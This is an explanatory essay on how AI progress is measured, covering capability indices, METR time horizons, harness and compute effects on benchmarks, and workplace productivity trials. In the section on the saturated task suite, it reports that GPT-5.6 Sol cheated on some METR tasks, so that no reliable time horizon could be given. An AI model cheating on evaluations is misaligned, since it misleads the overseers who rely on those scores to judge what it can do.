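Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but see no strong reason to exclude it. They give a full range of 1x to 50x, where 1x would mean no software progress. Measured as the capability gained each year without extra training compute, the range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of the total gain. This range is too wide to forecast precisely what would happen if training compute stopped growing.

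The word "software" is also too narrow for b, which includes anything that raises scores without more training compute, such as better data and the extra test-time compute that reasoning models use. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from compute that users pay for with each answer. The equation assumes that new methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

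### Time horizons

METR's time horizon rests on almost the same S-shaped curve as the ECI. The probability that a model completes a task is:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. So ln h takes the place of capability and ln t takes the place of difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas METR measures it by timing people. METR's result is therefore in units of time, which people understand, though METR has to pay professionals to do very long tasks.

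METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, and for some it uses estimates. An AI model in a harness then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for signs of cheating. METR fits the curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate.

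The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for the model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures give the curve a slope of about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 95% horizon of under 2 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

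METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 7-second figure is therefore not a measurement. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar.

A model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours can succeed every time on some 2-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These times are for people new to the project. Someone who already knows it may do in 20 minutes what a freelancer needs 2 hours to do.

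In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 has been faster, but the estimated rate depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR (2026) added tasks and revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

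Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than the trend in them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for these errors. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks in the same proportion shifts every horizon without changing how fast they grow. An error that varied with difficulty would be more serious. If METR had better people do the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short and recent progress too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

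The ECI and the time horizon show similar rates of progress. Ho and colleagues converted capability (C) into a horizon in minutes with the formula e^(3.69 × C − 4.58). The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, a little above METR's figure at the time. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every 4 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both conversions come from METR's horizons.

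### The end of the task suite

By 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. According to the *METR Benchmarking* page by Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that even the newly expanded suite was nearly saturated.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. It wasn't clear whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

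The ECI is a useful check here. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the ECI, though many people saw a sudden leap when it reached about 16 hours on METR's measure in May 2026. That result was weak evidence of faster progress, because it was at the edge of what METR's suite could measure and the ECI covers more kinds of task.

Cheating is another problem. METR could not produce a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives three figures:

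- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if the cheating runs are left out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 4 months. METR considered none of the three robust, but they are not equally bad. Counting cheating as success measures the wrong thing, because the model did not do the task. Counting it as failure may be too strict, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating works only if the model was no more likely to cheat on tasks it couldn't do, which is hard to believe.

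METR has since built a new suite with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling every 3.6 months.

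Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One round of results can't show how fast models are improving at such work, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that the 3.6-month figure applies to it.

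### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Any trend that looks exponential may be the first half of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and eventually levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. In their fit, the inflection point, where growth starts to slow and the curve reaches half its final height, had already passed on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

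That comparison favors the sigmoid. It squares errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, almost entirely determine the result. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the sum of squares, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 50% adds only 4. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues themselves say the two fits are not directly comparable.

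Later scores are a better test. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the curve had passed half its final height by then, it should level off at about 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes by the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is almost nine times the supposed limit. Changes in METR's tasks explain only part of the difference, because the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which would raise the limit only to about 7 hours.

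The single S-curve failed as a forecast, but Ge and colleagues did not offer it as one. They wanted to show that the data up to 2025 could not rule out a plateau. METR replied that growth showed no sign of slowing, and that when only the early part of a sigmoid is visible, small changes in the data can enormously change its estimated final height. The second point is right, but it also means that the early data could not rule out a plateau.

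Their other model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the capability of the base model and one for reasoning, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Each curve can at most double after its inflection point, so under this model the horizon would grow less than fourfold after June 2026. If the horizon continues to double every 3.6 months, it will exceed that limit within about seven months, in early 2027.

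Ge and colleagues also prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. On this view, the trend continued after 2024 because reasoning arrived as older methods were running out, and it will end if nothing replaces reasoning. Curve fitting cannot predict whether research will produce a replacement.

### Ranks and distances

Test scores might show only which model is better, not by how much. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 155 on some index. Scores rose 10 points in the first year and 15 in the second, so progress seems to have sped up by half. If the same models scored 130, 142 and 154 on another index, their order would be the same but there would be no acceleration.

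ECI points have a definite meaning in the statistical model. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a gain of 5 points always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whether the AI model starts at 12% or 98%. If the scale were badly stretched, real scores would not follow the S-shaped curves. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explains 71% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 40 it explains 81%. This is only rough support for the scale, because a somewhat different curve might fit about as well and imply a different change in the pace of progress.

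Forecasters can also use a unit from outside the tests, such as hours of human work, but they still have to choose a scale. If a time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2 and then to 4 over equal periods, its growth is constant when measured in doublings and increasing when measured in hours. Both descriptions are correct, so forecasters have to decide which one matters for their question.

The objection matters less for some uses of the scores than for others. Estimating when models will reach a certain level requires only a scale on which past progress was regular, and finding how long a rival company takes to match a given model requires only the ranking. But a claim that progress has become 1.9 times as fast, such as METR's estimate from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, depends on the distances between scores.

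### Models trained for the tests

If companies train models for particular benchmarks, scores can rise faster than capability on other work. The ECI data contain some signs of this. Claude models do better than the ECI predicts on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bug reports, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

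Combining 38 benchmarks makes it harder for one company to raise its overall score by training for a few of them. It doesn't help if every company concentrates on the same areas, such as programming and mathematics. Scores in those areas would then rise together, which would register as general capability in the statistical model. That model can't detect the problem because it tests for AI models that do unexpectedly well on one benchmark compared with others. The index also gives more weight to areas with more benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence.

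In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that a computer has to be able to score them. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too similar to its own staff. METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong with respect to the pace of progress, because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that errors in the human times hardly affect the doubling time. Witkin's criticism is much stronger when applied to how well AI performs real jobs.

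### Tests closer to paid work

The most direct check on a test score is to ask whether anyone would use the work that earned it. METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the SWE-bench tests, and they rejected half of it for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Maintainers also reject plenty of human-written code, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted is not entirely specific to AI.

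Even so, these rejections make a large difference to the estimated level of capability. If maintainers rejected half of all passing code regardless of task length, an agent that passed the tests 80% of the time would have only 40% of its work accepted. It would need to pass every test to reach 50%, so it might have no 50% horizon. The estimated pace of progress might not change, because accepted work would grow in proportion to passing work if the rejected share stayed at half. Accepted work would grow faster if newer models wrote cleaner code. One review isn't enough to determine whether the rejected share is changing.

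The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That figure predates all models released in 2026, so it is a useful baseline for measuring progress but weak evidence of what current agents can do.

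Pass rates this low also don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. METR's expenditure horizon avoids this problem by comparing costs. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Above that budget, the person becomes cheaper than the agent.

METR first tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, which comes to roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that survived checking. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

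These gains are small, and METR is very unsure of the human cost. But volunteers had already made the easy improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Although $3,300 buys little research, going from no improvement to a real one on such a task is a sign of progress.

Ordinary errands can also be hard for agents. ShellBench, which draws on more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents, tests them on tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. In one task, they overlooked picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

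Such results seem to contradict a time horizon of a working week, partly because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria, while an agent that arranges someone's afternoon has to notice things nobody mentioned. There is a similar gap in professional work, where OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed only 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October. On ShellBench, even the ranking of the models depended on the harness, with GPT-6 Astra beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one and losing to it in another.

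## Experiments that separate the model from the software, the compute and the user

Changing the harness changed which model led on ShellBench, so a benchmark score alone can't show how much of a gain came from the model. Researchers can find out by changing one part of a tool and keeping everything else the same. This is fairly easy with harnesses and computing budgets, since a program can repeat a task as often as needed. It is harder with users, because people learn from each attempt and can't come fresh to the same task with a different tool.

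### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win in as few actions as possible, measured against a typical person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The nonprofit published both results on the same day in September 2026.

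The harnesses differ in what they pass to the model from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chose to write, and it works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and shortens long conversations by replacing old material with a summary (compaction).

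The two headline figures also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
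| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

At maximum effort, changing only the harness adds 35.9 points. ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of about a point within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

More test-time compute doesn't explain the gain. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level of effort. On games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens overall. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The value of extra reasoning also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter, where scores had almost no room to improve.

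Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is the score to compare with those of other companies' models and earlier OpenAI models, which were tested in the same harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard-harness score of 7.8%. That makes the improvement look like 92 points, when in the Standard harness it was 55, still a very large gain between two successive models.

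There is a good case for counting context management as part of a model's capability. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex preserve that reasoning. The official harness then discarded it after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. On this argument, the official test measured the model under a handicap it doesn't have in ordinary use.

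ARC Prize replies that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. It now reports both figures because they measure different things. If underlying capability means what a model can do when people use it well, OpenAI's settings give the better estimate of Astra's level. But to measure progress, a forecaster would have to test older models under equally good conditions. OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is only a partial substitute for such a test, because it comes from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a separate, semi-private set.

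It is also hard to separate context management from outside help. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs an independent check. If it is confirmed, near-perfect scores with specially built harnesses don't distinguish Astra from an earlier model.

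### Fixed budgets and repeated attempts

Extra computing can inflate results in a similar way, especially when AI companies announce their successes without saying how many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids this by fixing the budget in advance. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

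GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different agent setup, which brought its total to 5. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run.

That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of test-time compute, because Epoch varied the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together. Some of the extra solutions may have come more from repeated attempts than from larger budgets. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, at costs of $47 to $271 each, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts. If the chance of solving such a problem is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, while three attempts will produce at least one solution about 70% of the time. Neither repeated attempts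 nor larger budgets helped on most of the benchmark, though, and 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

A pricing error gave Epoch something closer to a controlled comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their harness charged each attempt at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the official score. In the same run, the same agent therefore solved two conjectures within $300 and three within about $550. One extra solution is too few to establish a trend, and Astra might have paced its work differently if the harness had shown it the correct balance.

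The accident also shows that a fixed number of dollars doesn't buy a fixed amount of computing. If OpenAI halved Astra's price, the same model could do twice as much work for $300 and might score higher. A dollar budget is useful for measuring what a solution costs. Fixing the number of tokens is a better way to isolate the model, although different models' tokens also require different amounts of computing.

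*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) plots benchmark scores against the total tokens used. The benefit of larger token budgets varied sharply between benchmarks. Newer models did better mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably, rather than because they used tokens more efficiently. This is evidence that progress between generations did not come only from using more test-time compute. But the results hold only for the harnesses in the study, and where extra tokens helped little, they might help more with a different harness.

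The effect of the harness also varies by task. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on another set of open mathematical conjectures, neither a more elaborate agent nor a library of research papers changed accuracy relative to a basic agent. A forecaster therefore can't subtract the 36 points found on ARC-AGI-3 from gains elsewhere as a standard allowance for better software.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The rise from 2 to 17 in two months doesn't by itself show fast AI progress, because the 2 come from single attempts by one model, Astra, at $300 each, while the 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost. Some of the 17 came from extra attempts that Epoch ran with Astra.

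### Converting software gains into training compute

Even clean experiments produce results in different units, such as points on a game benchmark or numbers of solved conjectures. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a company would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. For example, suppose a new harness raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If a model trained with five times as much compute would score 55% in the old harness, the new harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 5x.

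Davidson and colleagues applied this to five kinds of improvement that companies can make after the main training run: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later summarised a review of 16 such methods as showing gains equivalent to using about five times the resources for pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage of training.

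A fivefold increase in training compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, according to a later estimate by Ho and colleagues. That is about half a year of progress at their average rate. The conversion is rough because their estimate is uncertain and because Davidson and colleagues measured gains on particular benchmarks rather than on a general scale.

Davidson and colleagues called their own work non-experimental. They compared results that other researchers had published, so they did not control what else differed between the tests. The forum post *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* lists further problems, including that the forecasts depend on an ill-defined "average task". It also calls for experiments on how well the techniques combine. Two techniques that each have a gain of 5x might together be worth 25x if they correct different mistakes,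 but little more than 5x if they correct the same ones. Some techniques also have no equivalent in training compute, since no amount of training would let a model without internet access look up this morning's share prices.

Researchers have since measured compute-equivalent gains directly, but for changes to pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that changed one component of a small language model's training at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model represents word order, and recorded how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x, and all of them together gave less than 10x. The experiments also removed several components at once, which is the right way to test whether their gains multiply. The results neither confirm nor refute the 2023 estimates, which are for harnesses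 and prompting.

### Different models for the same kind of worker

When results depend partly on the people using a tool, researchers can hold the task and interface fixed and assign the model at random. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked on realistic tasks, averaging about 26 minutes, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay.

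Trials that compare AI with no AI can't measure how quickly the benefit is growing. Merali estimated this by relating the time people took on tasks to the release date of the model they used. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8%, or 2 minutes on a 25-minute task. At that rate, halving the time would take more than eight years. This slow gain is compatible with rapid progress in the models, because participants had to read the task, write instructions and check the answers whichever model they used.

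Merali then divided the 8% between larger training runs and better algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute went with a 6% reduction in time, and compute grew about sixfold a year, so compute accounted for about 4.8 percentage points a year. Merali attributes the remainder to algorithms, which gives a split of 56% to compute and 44% to algorithms. (The rounded inputs give 58% and 42%, figures that also appear in the paper.)

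This split is much less certain than the total. The estimate for compute has a p-value of about 0.31, so if compute made no difference, an effect at least this large would still appear about 31% of the time. The standard error is about as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with compute explaining none of the gain or all of it. The estimate also comes from a regression on compute alone. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate may include some of the effect of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing models of different sizes within one family. Merali's remainder also includes whatever else changed, such as software improvements and users' learning.

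The results were weaker for agentic tasks, which required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8% per year of model progress, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 10.7% on analysis and writing. The agentic estimate is so imprecise that the true rates may not differ. Participants also used a plain chat window with limited tool access, so improvements in a model's ability to operate software would have had little effect on the results. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about progress in today's agents, which can work in files and programs themselves.

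For an earlier paper, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3% faster, about twice the effect in the later experiment, and lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. The productivity gain from a better model therefore seems to depend on the kind of work and the worker's skill, and no single figure converts training compute into productivity.

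In the later experiment, users' results differed most from the models' own capability when measured by quality. When Merali had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the average grade by half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People who worked with the models averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse, even though many of them would have earned more money for a higher grade. Someone who saw only the finished work would have concluded that the newer models were no better.

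### Replaying people's prompts

Users can also add to a model's improvement. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 1,893 people in December 2023. Each person saw a picture and tried at least ten times to recreate it by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. None of the participants knew which version they had.

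Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from every prompt and used another neural network to score each image's similarity to the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those with DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and refined their earlier attempts more often. To find out how much the change in prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts again on both models. They did all the reruns at the same time, in case OpenAI had changed the models since the experiment.

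Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2. Jahani and colleagues therefore attribute 51% of the total gain to the model and 49% to people's adaptation. Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 eliminated 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because it often added unwanted details or changed what people meant. OpenAI applied this rewriting by default, so a tester using the default settings would have seen less than half of the model's improvement.

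The experiment predates current tools and covers only one change of image model. DALL-E handled each prompt separately, while a current coding agent can inspect files, test its work and ask what the user meant. Such an agent may depend less on how people phrase their requests, but more on which jobs they choose and how well they check the results. The 49% is therefore not a good estimate of users' contribution today. Researchers could repeat the method by recording the instructions people give an old agent and running them on a new one.

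### Dividing a gain when the parts interact

The 51% also depends on an accounting choice. Suppose a firm gets a new model and a new harness, and someone tests all four combinations on the same tasks. These scores are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 30% | 60% |

The total gain is 40 points, from 20 to 60. If the firm changes the model first, the model adds 10 points and the harness adds 30, so the model's share is 25%. If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 5 points and the model adds 35, so the model's share is 88%. The shares differ because the new harness helps the new model much more than it helps the old model. Perhaps the harness lets the model run tests, but only the new model can interpret the results. The interaction, which is the part of the gain that appears only when both changes are present, is 60 − 30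 − 25 + 20 = 25 points.

Averaging the two orders credits the model with (10 + 35)/2 = 22.5 points, or 56%, and the harness with 17.5. Each share is what that part adds on its own plus half of the interaction. This method, which economists call the Shapley value, makes the shares add up to the whole and doesn't favour either part. But a firm that keeps its old harness should expect the new model to add 10 points, and a firm that already has the new harness should expect 35.

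In this example, the two parts complement each other, so whichever changes last gets more credit. In the Claude scores on SWE-bench Verified, the gains from a better harness and a better model partly overlapped, so the improvement that came first got more credit.

Jahani and colleagues' data contain all four combinations of model and prompts. On DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored 0.0020 higher than DALL-E 2 users' own prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the prompts change first, the model accounts for the remaining 0.0144, or 88% of the gain, compared with 51% if the model changes first. The average of the two orders is 70%. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, which matches what happens when a company releases a new model and people then get used to it. But their result doesn't mean that better prompting alone would have brought half of the improvement.

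For ARC-AGI-3, one of the four combinations of model and harness is missing: GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction on the same games as Astra. If the model changes first, it accounts for 60% of the 92-point gap between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%. If it changes last, it accounts for 73%, assuming Sol would gain the same 25 points from OpenAI's settings as it did on the public games, which makes the average 66%. This rough estimate suggests that the new model contributed more than the new harness in either order.

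The choice of scale can create an interaction too. Suppose the old model scores 50% in the old harness, and a new model and a new harness each multiply the odds of success by 4. Either change alone raises the score to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%. In percentage points, the model's share of the gain is 68% if it changes first and 32% if it changes last, because little room remains above 80%. On a log-odds scale, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses for scores, the model's share is half in either order.

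Each part added to the experiment doubles the number of combinations to test. With an old and a new version of the model, the harness, the computing budget and the users' instructions, there are 16 combinations, and researchers have to average over the 24 orders in which the four parts could be upgraded. If researchers have saved the users' instructions, as Jahani and colleagues did, software can run all 16. If people have to respond to the tool as they work, each combination needs its own group of participants, and the company may withdraw the old model before the study ends.

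## Trials of AI tools at work, and users' own estimates

Merali's participants worked on tasks an experimenter had set. People who choose their own work often know it well and have to satisfy demanding colleagues, so a tool may help them either more or less than it does in such an experiment. In 2025, METR studied experienced programmers working on their own projects and randomized when they could use AI. The programmers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

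### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

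The developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. They defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive with AI just by splitting one job into several. The projects' usual reviews also kept the quality of the work fairly even.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. After Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The raw average was 34% longer, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

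Before the work, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers' later estimate implies an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

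The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. Judging the effect of AI is harder, because a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. This difficulty may also explain why the slowdown persisted even though using AI was optional. Developers who knew that a tool was slowing them down could have stopped using it, unless they preferred it for other reasons, and some did say that working with AI took less effort.

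Screen recordings gave Becker and colleagues some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown:

- the developers' excessive optimism about AI
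- their close knowledge of the code
- the size and complexity of the projects
- the AI's unreliability
- unwritten knowledge about the projects that the AI lacked

They call this part of the analysis speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test many explanations separately.

Productivity results also depend on what a study measures. With AI allowed, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had predicted a task would take. A study that counted lines would have reported a large productivity gain, even though the work took 19% longer.

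Critics objected that the developers had too little practice. The technology executive Emmett Shear pointed out that only one had more than a week's experience with Cursor, and that this developer was about 20% faster with AI. One person is too few to settle the question, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, with no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But hardly anyone in the trial had much more experience than that, so it can't show how well a practiced user would have done.

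### What one level of uplift can show

The trial measured the direct impact of early-2025 tools in a setting difficult for AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to all programming, and that AI might help considerably with new projects or unfamiliar code. They also say that later models could speed up the same developers, and even the models of the time might have done so with better prompts or a better harness.

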